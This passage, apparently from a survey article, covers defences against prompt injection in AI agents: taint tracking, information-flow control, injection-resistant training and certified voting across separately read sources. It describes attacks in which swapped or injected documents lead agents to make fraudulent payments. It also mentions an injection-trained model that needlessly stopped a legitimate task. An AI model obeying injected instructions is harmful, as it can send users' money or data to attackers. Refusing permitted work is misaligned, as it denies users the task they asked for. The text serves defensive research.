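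Influence is harder to track when the agent doesn't copy any text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that examines finished runs for signs that untrusted content affected a later action, including in another session. On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while FIDES scored 0.522. However, the same researchers designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. NeuroTaint also doesn't provide a guarantee, because it misses some cases and detects the rest only after the run has finished.

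### When the agent has to use untrusted data

The main objection to these systems is that agents often have to act on untrusted data, and a label doesn't show whether the data is true. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent had endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, the software blocks both the attack and the task. The corridor robot has the same problem because it has to act on its distance readings.

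Even instructions in tool results can be legitimate. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed a verification code to change a password. The original model found the code with its tools and finished the task, but a version trained to resist prompt injection stopped and asked the user for the code. The paper's own training method teaches a model to behave as it would if the injected text weren't there. For one Gemma model on AgentDojo, this method reduced successful attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, while task completion fell by only one percentage point. That may be a better tradeoff for many users, but the method offers no proof of security, and the attacks were not designed to defeat the trained model.

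Defenders of information-flow control argue that limiting which actions false data can affect is enough to prevent many harms. Costa and colleagues accept that a malicious email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The user would get a useless message, but the attacker couldn't choose who receives it or make the agent send other private mail. When the quarantined model can only choose one of eight categories, the attacker controls at most three bits of its output.

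Limiting what untrusted content can influence works well when the worst actions don't depend on untrusted data. It is much weaker when a small piece of data can do serious harm. For example, "Is the path clear?" has a one-bit answer, and a wrong answer can cause a crash. Small influences also accumulate in long runs, since an attacker who controls twenty yes-or-no answers can choose among about a million sequences of decisions (original calculation).

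Labels also don't protect against errors the model makes on its own, because a false belief that it derives from trusted data gets a trusted label. Agents produced most of the falsehoods in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined.

### Reading sources separately and counting votes

If a decision must depend on untrusted data, using several sources can limit the effect of each one. Suppose an agent asks nine sources which of two roads is open. Seven say the north road and two say the south road, a margin of 5. Each source that switches from north to south reduces the margin by 2. After two switches, north still wins by 5 votes to 4, but a third would reverse the result. In general, corrupting any k sources cannot change the winning answer if its original margin is greater than 2k.

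This argument works only if the model reads each source in a separate conversation. In a shared transcript, one source could contain an instruction that changes how the model interprets the other eight, which could shift all nine votes. The vote also guarantees only that the answer won't change. The answer could still be wrong if most of the honest sources are mistaken.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models that answer questions from search results. For multiple-choice questions, the model answers once from each of ten passages, and the program counts the votes. The attacker inserts passages instead of changing existing ones, so each false passage adds only one vote, and the margin among the remaining passages has to be greater than k.

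Open-ended answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest". In one version, the program extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. To certify a question, the program works out which sets of keywords an attacker could produce, generates an answer from each set and takes the worst result.

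Xiang and colleagues, using Mistral-7B, could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one of the ten passages was false. Accuracy without an attack was 81%. For short open-ended answers to questions from the same collection, they could guarantee 38%, and accuracy without an attack was 71%. An ordinary system that read all ten passages together answered 69% of the open-ended questions correctly without an attack, but 5% under prompt injection.

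The guarantee no longer holds when half the passages are false. Xiang and colleagues also leave for later work questions that require combining several passages. This is a serious gap for agents, because they often need one source to interpret another.

### From answers to actions

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, extended voting in September 2026 to actions such as paying an invoice. The software checks each part of a payment separately:

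- Enough independent sources must agree on who should receive the money.
- The amount must be within a limit that the buyer authorised.
- The account must match the recipient's name at the bank and appear on a list of approved accounts, because usually only one document gives the account number.

If any check fails, the software refers the payment to a person.

When several sources report a value, the software accepts an answer if at most k sources disagree with it and no other answer passes the same test. If every honest source reports the truth, N sources are enough to recover the correct value when N > 2k. If one source is corrupted, three sources are therefore enough to recover the value, but two can only show that something is wrong.

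Sources that share an origin count as one independent source. In the software packages that Pandey and colleagues studied, two seemingly separate confirmations of where the code came from, a build record and a link from the project's page, both depended on GitHub. An attacker who took over the GitHub repository could therefore forge both.

They tested five models on payments, with five documents in each run. Each model had 80 runs, and in 54 of them one document contained an injection. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored every injection. When the other four models read all the documents together, they proposed the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked runs. With the voting software, no model made a wrong payment. Zero failures in 54 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% (original calculation), so the guarantee comes from the theorem and its assumptions, not from this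 test.

Pandey and colleagues list four limits. They haven't tested a fully adaptive attacker against live models, and their counts of independent sources are upper estimates. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that attackers can't forge a source's identity and that the model reads honest documents correctly. Because the same model reads every document, a systematic misreading could affect all the votes at once. In a separate test with 654 readings of honest documents per setup, no two honest documents in a run produced the same wrong value.

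The last limit is that independent sources are scarce. Of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, only about 15% appeared on the lists of three or more apparently separate authorities, and about three-quarters appeared on just one authority's list. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent confirmations of their origin, but none did once all confirmations that depended on GitHub were counted as one.

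The same rule about shared origins would matter for an agent's own memory, though Pandey and colleagues don't test this. The false 4 metres from step 10, the note from step 12 and a later summary all come from one reading, so they count as one source, not three. Twenty readings from one broken sensor also count as one source. Unless the software records where each entry came from, a false reading could win a vote just because the agent has repeated it.
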